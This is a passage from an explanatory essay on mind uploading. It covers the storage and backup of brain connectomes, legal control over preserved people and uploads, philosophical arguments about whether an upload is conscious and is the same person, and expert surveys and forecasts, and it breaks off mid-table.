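| Raw images of the whole brain | 1,700,000 | 56 million |
| Raw images of one cubic millimetre | 1.4 | 47 |
| Synapse list, 42 bits each | 0.8 | 27 |
| Synapse list, 100 bytes each | 15 | 500 |

A list of every connection in the brain would take up less space than the raw images of one cubic millimetre of brain tissue. If drives cost $15 a terabyte, storing the list would cost about $12,000, while storing raw images of the whole brain would cost about $25 billion.

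But the software that traced the neurons will have made mistakes, and nobody can correct them once the images are deleted. Later research may also show that something missing from the list, such as a synapse's exact position or the shape of a neighbouring cell, affects how the brain works. The last row allows 100 bytes for such details and still takes up only about a hundred-thousandth as much space as the images, but this would be a sensible compromise only if scientists already knew which details to include. Until they do, the safest and most compact archive may be the preserved brain itself, which holds all of this information in little more than a litre.

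### Backups, errors and old formats

Small errors in the files would hardly matter. Manufacturers typically rate large hard drives for about one unreadable block in every 10¹⁵ bits read, so reading the whole list would produce around six. Each block holds the details of some 800 synapses, so about 5,000 of the 150 trillion synapses would be lost. But damage to the index that records where each neuron's entries begin could make the whole list unusable. Archivists guard against both problems by storing a checksum, a short number calculated from the data, with each file. If the checksum no longer matches the data, they replace the file with a good copy.

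Keeping several copies of a digital mind protects it well against accidents that destroy one copy at a time. Suppose there are three copies, each with a 1 per cent chance of being lost in any year, and the keepers replace any lost copy at the end of the year. The chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a million, or about one in a thousand over 1,000 years. If there is also a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of something that destroys every copy, such as a faulty update, a bankruptcy or a government order, the chance of losing the mind over 1,000 years rises to 63 per cent. More copies reduce this second risk only if different people keep them, in different countries and on different software.

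The files also have to remain usable. In 1986 the BBC published a digital portrait of Britain on special laser discs, and within about 15 years hardly anyone had a machine that could read them. An upload depends even more on its software. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the synapse list is part of the brain's state x, which can't be run without the rule f that computes the next state. An archive would have to include that rule. Ideally it would also include a plain description that programmers could use to rewrite the rule for new hardware, and tests to confirm that the new version behaves like the old one.

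Unlike an archived mind, which is an unchanging file, a running mind changes constantly and needs continuous computing power. Fudan University's brain-sized simulation used 14,000 chips and would have needed about 1.7 million to reach natural speed, if speed rose in proportion to the number of chips. With hardware like that, storing a mind would be far cheaper than running it, and people who ran out of money might spend long periods switched off. They would not notice the gap, but the world would have changed by the time they were switched back on.

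A running mind also diverges from its backup. If 1 per cent of its synapses changed each day, recording each day's changes would take about 10 terabytes. Someone restored from a month-old backup would be missing a month of memories, even if the restored copy were the same person.

### Control over preserved people and uploads

A preserved person is legally dead, so relatives, courts and the storage organisation decide what happens to the body. In the United States, cryonics organisations usually receive it as an anatomical gift, the arrangement used to leave bodies to science. Such a gift can override the wishes of relatives. Orville Richardson had signed up with Alcor, one of the two largest cryonics organisations, but when he died in 2009 his brother and sister buried him. An Iowa appeals court ruled in 2010 that Alcor was entitled to have his body dug up. In 2016 the English High Court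 allowed the mother of a dying 14-year-old to arrange her cryopreservation against her father's objections, though the judge stressed that he was settling a family dispute and not approving of cryonics.

A legal right to a preserved body doesn't guarantee money for its upkeep. In the 1970s, nine bodies in a vault in Chatsworth, California, thawed after the Cryonics Society of California ran short of money. Nectome plans to set aside and invest enough from each sale to cover 100 years of storage. The fund could last indefinitely if its returns stayed at least one percentage point above the rise in storage costs and nobody spent the money on anything else.

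An upload would have even less protection. The law has no category for it, so a court might well treat the files as property. European Union data protection law lets people demand that companies erase their personal data, but it does not cover the dead. A 2024 Utah law bars the state government from recognising artificial intelligence as a legal person, and a court would have to decide whether the ban covers software copied from a human brain. The political rights of such minds would depend on similar decisions.

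Whoever runs the computer could pause, copy, edit or delete the mind on it. At 100 gigabits per second, copying the synapse list would take less than 18 hours. Changing a number in the file would be easy, but changing one belief without damaging others would require much better neuroscience than exists now.

Hanson's economy of copied minds depends on uploads agreeing to the work, but an operator could get around a refusal without editing the upload. Suppose an uploaded lawyer has a 10 per cent chance of accepting a bad contract, depending on her mood and how the operator words the offer. Each time she refuses, the operator restarts her from the same backup and rewords the offer. After 20 attempts there is an 88 per cent chance that she has agreed at least once, and the version that agreed remembers being asked only once. Her signature would mean very little unless someone independent logged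 every time she was run.

Encryption could protect an archived mind. The owner might split the key among five trustees so that any three could unlock the file. The file would still be recoverable if two trustees were lost, and two dishonest trustees could not unlock it on their own. Protecting a running mind is much harder because ordinary processors have to decrypt data before they can work on it. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for something as large as a brain.

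Deletion is even harder to guarantee. A person could sign a contract requiring every copy of their mind to be erased if the people holding it became cruel, but no inspection can prove that nobody kept another copy. Each additional keeper of a backup makes accidental loss less likely but theft more likely, so a person who fears misuse more than death might reasonably choose to have only one copy, or none.

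## Philosophical arguments about consciousness and survival in uploading

Anyone who pays to become an upload is assuming that the upload will be conscious and that it will be the same person as the customer. A conscious upload would have subjective experiences, such as the taste of coffee, which a stone presumably lacks. An upload of a mathematician might write her proofs without feeling anything, or it might feel everything she would have felt and still be a new person who wrongly remembers her childhood as its own.

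Functionalists believe that a mind depends on what its parts do, not on what they are made of, so they expect an accurate enough emulation to be conscious. Their critics think that consciousness needs living tissue, or a kind of physical circuit that ordinary computers lack. Nobody has an instrument that detects consciousness, so both sides argue mostly from thought experiments.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

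*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) gives the best-known argument on the functionalist side. Chalmers argues that any two systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences, provided that organisation is described in enough detail to determine how they would behave. A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside input.

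His "fading qualia" argument imagines a surgeon who swaps a person's neurons for silicon chips. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. The argument has five premises:

1. A chip could do everything that a neuron does to its neighbours.
2. Swapping all the neurons for such chips, a few at a time, would preserve the person's functional organisation, and so would never change what they say or do.
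3. If the all-silicon brain is unconscious, then consciousness either vanished suddenly along the way or faded.
4. It did not vanish suddenly, because swapping one neuron could not switch off a whole mind.
5. It did not fade, because a rational, attentive person could not be badly wrong about what they are experiencing.

It follows that the all-silicon brain is conscious.

To illustrate premise 5, Chalmers imagines Joe, whose brain is half silicon. At a basketball game, Joe praises the bright red uniforms although he sees only a faded pink, and he complains about the noise although he hears only a distant rumble. His reasoning is intact, but he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers admits that this case involves no contradiction, but he finds it much more plausible that Joe's experiences never faded. Some patients who have gone blind do insist that they can see, but Chalmers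 replies that, unlike Joe, they have damaged reasoning.

Critics who accept that the chips could work usually deny premise 5. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, reports Ned Block's objection that the argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on the material, Joe's experience would change, but he might not notice. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, compares someone like Joe to a person with Alzheimer's disease whose electronic assistant supplies every forgotten name. If the assistant worked perfectly and the patient did not know it was there, he would never notice how much of his mind he had lost.

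Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument is harder for these critics to answer. It uses almost the same device as Moravec's imaginary operation, in which a patient presses a button to switch between living tissue and a program. Suppose that a silicon copy of a brain sees blue where the original sees red. If surgeons turn one into the other in ten equal steps, at least one step must make a noticeable difference, because ten unnoticeable changes cannot add up to the difference between red and blue. The surgeons then install the chips for that step beside the neurons they would replace, with a switch between them. Each flip of the switch changes the colour the patient sees as he looks at an apple, but he notices nothing.

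Chalmers finds this absurd, but Schwitzgebel (2010) disagrees in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*. People presumably notice their experiences because some parts of the brain respond to signals from other parts. If the chips send exactly the same signals to the front of the brain as the neurons did, the patient will reach the same judgement about what he sees, whether or not his experience has changed.

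Chalmers reasonably replies that the molecules in everyone's brain change all the time, so if experience could change without anyone noticing, people's qualia might be changing unnoticed now. A critic can respond that swapping one protein for an identical one is much less drastic than swapping a living cell for a chip. The two arguments therefore make it harder to deny that a silicon brain would be conscious, but they do not prove that it would be. They mainly persuade people who already trust that they would judge their own experience correctly, even in circumstances no human has been in.

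Premise 4 also has critics. Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez (2024), in an abstract on PhilArchive, warn against assuming that an abrupt change must have an abrupt cause. A ruler under slowly increasing pressure, for example, will suddenly buckle. Chalmers had anticipated such examples. The ruler still passes through every position in between, and a mind that changed in the same way would briefly be in Joe's condition.

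### Three theories on which an upload might feel nothing

The philosopher John Searle held that the biology of the brain causes consciousness, and that running a program is not enough to cause it. He called this view biological naturalism. In his "Chinese Room" thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to copy out symbols that make good answers. He behaves as if he understood Chinese, but he is only matching shapes. Searle thought that a computer does the same, however well it imitates a person. He thought that something other than a brain could be conscious, but only if it had the brain's power to cause consciousness.

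Functionalists usually answer that the man is only one part of the system and any understanding belongs to the whole. Chalmers makes this reply harder to dismiss by connecting the room to a real brain. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who does the neuron's job. The tiny people then take over one another's work, keeping written records, until one of them does all of it. If the functional organisation stays the same at every step, the fading qualia argument applies to the room as well.

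In Searle's version of neuron replacement, the patient goes blind as the chips take over. He wants to cry out, but he hears his own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers objects that nothing in the brain could produce the patient's horror, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and the chips are doing what the lost neurons would have done. This is a strong objection to Searle's version, but it does not affect the version that Block and Schwitzgebel defend, in which the patient never notices.

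Searle also liked to say that a simulated storm gets nobody wet. In a discussion of the LessWrong forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, one commenter points out that a simulated calculator really adds. Both examples are correct, but they don't show whether simulating consciousness would produce it, as with addition, or not, as with wetness.

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, ties consciousness to physical cause and effect. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts, taken as a whole, affect one another more than they would if the system were split at its weakest point. Suppose two switches each copy the other's last position. Cutting either link reduces the pair's influence on its own future, so the pair is integrated. If one switch copies the other but never affects it, the pair can be split without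 loss, and its integrated information is zero.

On this theory, a computer's consciousness depends on its physical wiring, not its program. A living neuron acts directly on thousands of others. In an ordinary computer, the number that represents that neuron sits in memory until a processor fetches it, and the same circuits update one neuron after another. In 2024 Graham Findlay and colleagues, including Tononi, applied the theory to a simple computer that exactly simulated a small network, and found that the two could behave identically without having the same experience. An upload on ordinary hardware could therefore act exactly like the mathematician and feel little or nothing. The theory allows that an artificial brain might be conscious if its chips were wired together like neurons.

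Functionalists can extend Chalmers's argument to this case. Once chips have replaced all of a patient's neurons, they could pass their work to an ordinary computer by radio, a few at a time, and the patient would never report a difference. Tononi's supporters have to say that he lost his experience anyway. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that, by the measure Tononi's theory uses, a large enough arrangement of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a human, even if it did nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that a simple grid of gates could be conscious, which many people would take as a reason to doubt his theory.

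Seth uses "biological naturalism" differently from Searle, for the claim that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He supports this partly by attacking premise 1. Nitric oxide, which neurons use as a signal, spreads freely through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Some spikes may help protect a neuron from harmful by-products of its own metabolism, and a chip has no metabolism. Seth concludes that it may be impossible to separate what a brain does from what it is.

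A functionalist can answer that an emulation could include nitric oxide and metabolism as extra variables. Chalmers adds that if silicon cannot match what neurons do, his principle is unaffected, because it concerns only systems that have the same organisation. But this would not reassure someone hoping to become an upload, because, as Mogensen explains in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only brain cells to have the organisation that consciousness needs. This part of Seth's case is a serious problem for any emulation that models only neurons and synapses. The best models of the fly's brain leave out most of the chemistry he describes.

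The rest of his case is more speculative. Seth argues that feelings such as hunger and fear help regulate the body, and that this regulation extends down to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves. A computer does not rebuild itself, and simulating a cell's metabolism does nothing to keep the computer running, so consciousness may depend on being alive.

Functionalists reply that Seth links feeling to self-regulation, and that machines can regulate themselves too. Kleiner similarly argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. Godfrey-Smith (2025), though sympathetic to Seth, thinks in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* that he was probably wrong to rely so heavily on the theory that brains work by predicting their inputs. What counts as life is also disputed. Gardels (2026), in *Only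 What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, contrasts Seth with Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika, who call life "inherently computational". If they are right, a sufficiently detailed emulation might count as alive. Seth claims to have made functionalism less plausible, not to have disproved it.

### Parfit's teletransporter

Even if functionalists are right and an upload is conscious, it could still be a different person from the original. A person's perfect twin would have the same organisation and the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed that person, the twin's survival would not save them. Chalmers (2014) therefore treats survival as a separate question from consciousness in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from a paper he published in 2010.

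Most discussions of whether a person survives uploading start from two stories in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one, a traveller steps into a scanner on Earth, which records the state of every cell in his body and destroys him. A machine on Mars receives the data by radio and builds an exact replica from new matter. The replica remembers stepping into the scanner and feels as if he has made the journey.

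In what Parfit calls the "branch-line" case, the traveller later uses a new scanner that doesn't destroy him. He walks out on Earth and talks to his replica on Mars, then learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days. The replica promises to love the traveller's wife and finish his book, but the traveller still expects to die. If the man on Mars is obviously not him now, it is hard to see why an identical man would have been him after the earlier trip.

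Philosophers disagree about both stories because they disagree about what a person needs to continue existing. The table shows what four theories imply about uploading, assuming the upload is conscious. The last column covers only restarting the same tissue, because scanning a preserved brain is destructive scanning after a delay.

| Theory | Destructive scan | Copy made, original unharmed | Gradual replacement | Preserved brain restarted |
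|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity, without branching | You survive | Strictly, neither is you | You survive | You survive if enough of your mind does |
| Animalism | You die | You are the original | You last only as long as your body lives | Only if the animal itself revives |
| Closest continuer | You survive | You are the original | You survive | You survive |
| Branching identity | You survive | You continue as both | You survive | You survive |

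Supporters of psychological continuity think a person survives as long as overlapping chains of memory, character and intention continue. A single upload would continue those chains, but so would two uploads from the same scan. Two distinct people cannot both be identical to one person, so most supporters add a rule that the chains must not branch.

In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Olson attacks this rule by imagining Martians who secretly scan his brain and run the copy on a computer. Under the rule, he would cease to exist mid-sentence, and a new person with his body would finish the sentence without anyone noticing.

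Olson defends animalism, the view that people are animals. An animal can replace all its matter over time, but not all at once, so nobody can send one anywhere as information. Olson argues that no one could point to a computer and say it was once a microscopic embryo. Animalism handles copying better than any of its rivals, because the original animal stays where it is. It does worse with brain transplants. If a surgeon moved someone's brain into another body, most people would expect the person to go with it, but animalism implies otherwise, because a brain is not a whole animal. For the same reason, animalism offers little hope to cryonics customers who preserve only their heads.

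In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick argued that a person continues as whoever most closely follows from them, provided the resemblance is close enough. On this view, the upload is you if the scan destroys your brain, but not if your brain survives. This matches many people's reactions, but it makes survival depend on somebody else. If a power cut saved the original at the last moment, the upload would not be you, even though the upload itself would be no different.

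Michael Cerullo's theory of branching identity holds that consciousness continues in every successor with at least half of the original's psychological structure, so it can continue in both the original and a copy. His evidence comes partly from patients who, after surgery to cut the main link between the halves of the brain, behave in some tests as if they had two minds. Cerullo writes of continuous consciousness instead of identity, which avoids a contradiction. If the original and the upload were each identical to the person before the scan, they would have to be identical to each other, yet one could be in pain while the other was asleep. He also concludes that destructive uploading is the better way to extend life, because copying leaves behind a biological branch that will die. However, the person on that branch might reasonably prefer to go on living.

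### One per cent a month

Chalmers thinks gradual replacement is the safest way to upload. He imagines Dave, whose doctors replace 1 per cent of his brain each month with circuits that do the same job. After 100 months, none of his biological brain is left. It seems wrong to say that Dave died in any particular month. If he is the same person each month as he was the month before, then he is the same person at the end as he was at the start.

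A critic could say that Dave's survival is a matter of degree, like that of a heap of sand losing its grains. Chalmers replies that people's brains also replace their matter over the years, and nobody thinks this slowly kills them. He thinks the case for survival is even stronger if Dave stays awake throughout, because an unbroken stream of consciousness seems to him an extremely strong reason to think a person has survived.

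He then imagines speeding up the process. If Dave survives 100 months of replacement, he should survive 100 hours of it, and probably 100 seconds. At the limit, the doctors replace the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading. If there is no speed at which Dave would stop surviving, he survives destructive uploading as well.

Chalmers doesn't fully trust this last step. He thinks a pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages are essential to survival. When doctors replace 1 per cent of a brain, the new part works with the other 99 per cent before anything else changes. In an instant replacement, no part of the new brain ever works with the old one. This difference explains why someone might accept gradual uploading and refuse a scan. It also makes a very fast gradual procedure risky, because the new parts might not have time to start working with the old ones. Chalmers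 is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan.

### Is a person a pattern?

Supporters of uploading often say that a person is a pattern, like a tune that different instruments can play. In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider calls this view "patternism" and objects that it confuses a program with the thing that runs it. A program is abstract, like an equation, so it can't have a location, feel pain or cause anything, as a person can. She considers an improved version in which the mind is whatever runs the program. But then a brain and a computer running the same program are two separate things, and patternism no longer explains how anyone could move from one to the other.

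Olson argues that patterns cannot change. If people move chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs form a new pattern, but the square itself does not become round. Since people do change, for example by falling asleep, Olson concludes that they cannot be patterns. Goldwater's *Uploads, Faxes, and You* concludes that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract objects, in which case one person could have many instances, just as a book can have many copies.

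These objections work against the claim that a person literally is an abstract pattern. A supporter of uploading can make the more modest claim that a person is more like a game of chess than like the board it is played on. Two people might begin a game in a café and finish it by post, on different boards. The game isn't an abstract pattern, because it begins, changes with each move, and ends, yet it moved from the café by a transfer of information. If people are like games in this way, uploading could work, but the comparison doesn't show that they are. And if two pairs of friends finished the same game on two boards, it would be rather pointless to ask which game was the original.

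### Does survival matter?

Parfit thought the question about the traveller was pointless in a similar way. Suppose that surgeons transplant each half of a patient's brain into a different body, and that either half can support her memories and character. If only one transplant works, she survives. If both work, she can't be both of the resulting people, and nothing makes her one rather than the other, so strictly speaking she no longer exists. But her relation to each of them is just as good as it would have been if the other transplant had failed. Parfit concluded that the success of both transplants cannot be as bad as death. He thought people should care about the psychological connection, which he called relation R, and not about whether the future person is strictly them. On this view, the dying traveller on the branch line has lost very little.

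Olson replies by imagining that kidnappers are about to scan his brain without harming it and create a computer person just like him. They will then make him choose whether they torture the man with his body or the computer person. Both will have the same psychological connection to him. If that connection is all that matters, he should not care which one they torture. But he says he would much rather it were the computer person, and he suspects most people would say the same.

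Parfit's supporters can treat this preference as a habit that evolution gave to creatures with only one body. That may be right, but Parfit's own argument depends on intuitions about split brains, which may be no more reliable. Olson admits that he might be wrong about what is in his interest.

### Why no test settles either question

Tests can show that an emulation has failed, for example if the upload cannot remember its wedding or do the work it used to do, but passing them would not show that the upload is conscious. Functionalists and Searle would both predict that an accurate emulation will say "I am conscious". Someone who thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the upload was conscious should think the same after hearing this, because the upload would have said it either way. Measurements inside the computer have the same weakness, because they would only confirm that the emulation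 works as its builders intended.

Schneider has proposed better tests. In one, surgeons replace a small part of a patient's brain with a chip and ask the patient whether any experience is missing. A report of blindness would be useful evidence that this chip doesn't work. But if the chip matches the neurons perfectly, the patient will report no change, whatever the patient feels. In another test, researchers keep an AI from learning how people talk about consciousness, then ask it about ideas such as life after death. An upload can't take this test fairly, because the scan copies everything the person knew.

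The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects uploads to be so convincing that people will accept them, and he expects the uploads to get angry with anyone who doesn't. Agar answers that persuasiveness is not evidence of truth, and compares it to a subprime lender's skill at convincing people they can afford a mortgage. Kurzweil himself wrote, in an exchange with Searle in *The New York Review of Books*, that objective measurement cannot penetrate subjective experience. Chalmers also expects most people to be convinced once their friends have partly silicon brains. His prediction is plausible, but it is not evidence that they will be right.

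Identity is even harder to test. In another of Olson's examples, an Austrian and a British society have the same scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The Austrians want to bring him back to life, while the British want only a replica to question about his work, because they fear the questioning would traumatize the real Wittgenstein. Both would have to run the same program, and both would get someone who says he is Wittgenstein. Neither could find out by questioning him whether Wittgenstein had returned, because a perfect replica would give the same answers.

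### Agar's wager

If nobody can find out in advance whether an upload would be conscious and the same person, anyone who considers uploading has to bet. Agar compares the choice to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God. A person who uploads gets much greater powers if both conditions hold and dies if either fails, while a person who refuses stays alive and can still have treatments and implants that leave the brain in place. Agar argues that even a 20 per cent chance of death is enough to make uploading irrational.

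His argument depends on the values of the outcomes, but he gives none. Here, death counts as 0, a healthy person's future without uploading as 100, and the few months a dying person might have left as 2. The table shows the expected value of a destructive upload, which is the chance of surviving it multiplied by the value of a successful one.

| Chance that the upload is conscious and is you | If success is worth 120 | If success is worth 300 |
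|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96 | 240 |
| 40% | 48 | 120 |
| 5% | 6 | 15 |

Suppose that not uploading is worth 100 to a healthy person and a failed upload is worth 0. The person should upload only if the chance of survival multiplied by the value of success is above 100. With an 80 per cent chance of survival and a success worth 120, the result is 96, so Agar is right that the person should refuse. But if success is worth 300, the person should accept even a 40 per cent chance, because the result is 120.

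Agar therefore has to show that success is not worth much more than an ordinary healthy future. He points out that most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, because the first million already buys most of what they want. Likewise, a long and healthy biological life would satisfy most of people's current desires. He adds that a vastly more intelligent mind might stop caring about its own children, which could make success worth less than staying human. This argument is reasonable for someone who likes their life as it is, but less convincing for someone who wants above all to understand things that no human brain can.

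The philosopher Neil Levy objects in *Searle's wager* that people can't avoid every action that might kill them, because too many actions might. This objection would defeat a rule against ever risking death, but as John Danaher explains in *Should we Upload Our Minds?* (2011), the crucial premise of Agar's argument compares expected payoffs, and driving to work passes that comparison easily because the risk is tiny.

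The table probably makes uploading look more promising than it is, because a person survives only if the upload is conscious and is also that person, so the two probabilities have to be multiplied. If someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the upload will be conscious, and a 50 per cent chance that a conscious upload will be them, their estimates imply only a 40 per cent chance of surviving.

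Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for someone with terminal cancer, though he expects medicine to cure such diseases before uploading becomes possible. If a dying person has only 2 units of value to lose and successful uploading is worth 120, they should accept any chance of survival above 1.7 per cent. Someone who waits until after death to have their brain preserved loses only the money the procedure costs.

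Agar's wager treats death as the worst outcome, but whoever controls an upload could make its life worse than death. Suppose a dying person has a 35 per cent chance of a good life as an upload, which they value at 120, and a 5 per cent chance of waking up under the control of someone cruel, which they value at −1,000. The expected value is 42 − 50 = −8, so they should refuse, even with only months to live. If the upload is conscious but is a different person, then someone who never agreed to the procedure would suffer any cruelty, not the dying person.

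## Surveys and forecasts of uploading and superintelligence

Anyone weighing Agar's wager needs a rough probability that an upload would work. No experiment can yet provide one, so several teams have asked experts for estimates. These vary a great deal with who answered and the wording of the questions.

### Neuroscientists on memory

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists in late 2024 for *What are memories made of?* (2025). Of these, 33 had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and 279 had contributed to a computational neuroscience conference. Despite an offer of $75 or $20 for finishing the survey, 12.1 per cent of the 273 engram researchers reached and 7.3 per cent of the 3,830 people from the conference replied.

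Such low response rates would be a serious problem if enthusiasts for uploading were more likely to reply, but the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which makes this less likely. However, the researchers have a stake in the answers. Kendziorra runs a company that preserves people, McKenzie works for a brain preservation organisation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book in favour of preservation.

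In the survey, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, rather than of molecular details. When asked whether someone could in principle read a particular memory from a static snapshot of a brain, even one that included its molecules, 45.6 per cent agreed and 32.1 per cent disagreed. These views are compatible, since nearly half the respondents thought that reading a memory might also require recordings of the living brain's activity.

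The researchers then asked how likely it was that an animal's brain, successfully preserved by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories in theory. The median estimate was 41 per cent, but the answers peaked near 10 and 75 per cent, so the median is not typical of either group. Respondents also tended to assume that their colleagues would give similar estimates to their own.

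The median estimate for a full emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memories was 40 per cent if researchers had the preserved brain and recordings from other members of its species, and 62 per cent if they had also recorded that animal's own neurons beforehand. The lower figure is more relevant to people, since nobody can record most of a human brain's neurons. Both figures assume ideal preservation and concern what is possible in theory, so they are not estimates of the chance that a preserved customer will be revived.

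### Physicians and people who work in preservation

In October 2025 the same three researchers surveyed 334 American physicians for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026). They used Sermo, an online platform that pays verified doctors to answer surveys. They set a quota for each specialty and closed the survey when they had filled the quotas, so it has no ordinary response rate. The survey title that doctors saw mentioned preservation after death, which may have attracted doctors interested in the subject.

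For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work in preservation. They invited 46 people, mostly conference speakers and their contacts, and 22 (48 per cent) replied.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientists | Chance that an ideally preserved animal brain could in theory yield an emulation with its memories | 40% (median) |
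| Physicians | Chance that an intact preserved brain keeps much of the information behind memory and personality | 25.5% (median) |
| Preservation practitioners | Chance that emulation will ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025 | 62% (mean) |

The practitioners had the most reason to be optimistic, and the question's wording also encouraged optimism. Reviving a single person would count as success, and they had to assume that technology would advance as far as it can and that the preserved bodies would last until then. Their views were much closer to the neuroscientists' when both groups answered the same question about memory, with 81 per cent of practitioners agreeing that memory lies mainly in connections and synaptic strengths.

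The physicians' question described a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, whose scans and biopsies showed intact synapses and well-preserved molecules. It therefore excluded the damage that most preserved brains have suffered. Most physicians are not experts on memory, so their figure of 25.5 per cent is weak evidence about whether uploading could work. Their views on the law may matter more. When a patient has chosen assisted dying, 44.3 per cent of the physicians thought it should be legal to begin preservation once the patient is unconscious but before the heart stops, and 28.8 per cent thought it should not. Legalising this would largely remove the delay that now causes so much damage.

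### Survival, consciousness and public opinion

Philosophers tend to doubt that a person would survive being uploaded. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, about 23 per cent of those invited. One question, listed in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" About 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards death and about 27 per cent towards survival. For Parfit's teletransporter, the split was closer, at 40 per cent for death and 35 per cent for survival. Both procedures destroy the original brain, so the difference between the two results probably reflects doubts about whether software can be conscious or be a person.

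People who might use the technology are more hopeful. Among the preservation practitioners, 73 per cent at least leaned towards regarding an emulation as a real revival. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* (Marty, 2023), 43 per cent of cryonics supporters said they cared as much about their uploaded self in 200 years as about themselves today. People who think uploading is death have little reason to join either group, so these figures mostly reflect self-selection.

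For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about "digital minds", which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. They recruited respondents through research groups, policy organisations and professional contacts. The sample included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI, 20 philosophers and other academics, and seven professional forecasters. Respondents gave a median probability of 90 per cent that digital minds are possible in principle, and 88 per cent that some brain simulations could have experiences. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously.

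The two surveys are compatible, because a conscious upload could still be a new person. But quoting only the 90 per cent figure would be very misleading about how many experts expect to survive uploading.

There is less research on public attitudes. In 2018 Michael Laakasuo and colleagues reported four studies, with a total of 952 participants, that used a story about a scientist who copies his mind onto a computer while his body dies. People who were easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned him more, and science fiction fans condemned him less. Later work has linked fear of death to approval of uploading. These studies explain why people's views differ but cannot show how many would accept uploading if a clinic offered it.

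The evidence on enhancement is better. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 American adults about brain chips that would let healthy people process information much faster and more accurately. Fifty-six per cent thought widespread use of the chips would be bad for society, and 13 per cent thought it would be good. Yet 77 per cent favoured using implants to help paralysed people move. Public support for today's clinical trials is therefore a poor guide to how people would react to implants meant to help them keep up with AI.

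### Superintelligence in the 2020s or 2040s, uploads in the 2120s

The neuroscientists also estimated when someone would first emulate the brain of a worm, a mouse and a human.

| | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These dates are medians of answers chosen from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125, so the date for humans is especially rough. The order of the dates and the long gaps between them make sense given how little of even a worm's behaviour existing models reproduce.

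Forecasts for AI are much earlier. The best-known survey, in late 2023, received answers from 2,778 AI researchers, a response rate of about 15 per cent. Sarma and colleagues report that its median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. This standard is close to superintelligence as defined here, though it also covers physical work.

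The AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects much faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term roughly means AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

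Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR thinks Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It also thinks AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

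Under either AI forecast, superintelligence arrives long before human uploads. The gap between the medians is 78 years using AI researchers' forecast of 2047, and nearly a century using the forecast of around 2028. Caviola and Saad's respondents also thought AI was more likely to come first, giving machine-learning systems a median 50 per cent chance of being the first digital minds and brain simulations 15 per cent.

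### If AI did the neuroscience

The gap between the two medians is probably too long, because the neuroscientists' question about dates did not mention AI. Some may have allowed for faster research, but few people who expected superintelligence by 2047 and thought it would work on neuroscience would choose 2125 for the first human emulation. Several of Caviola and Saad's respondents did suggest that AI could speed up emulation.

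How much time AI could save depends on how much of the work it can hurry. Suppose that a human emulation would take another 95 years from 2030 at the ordinary pace, and that AI then makes some of the work ten times faster:

| Share of the work AI cannot hurry | First human emulation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
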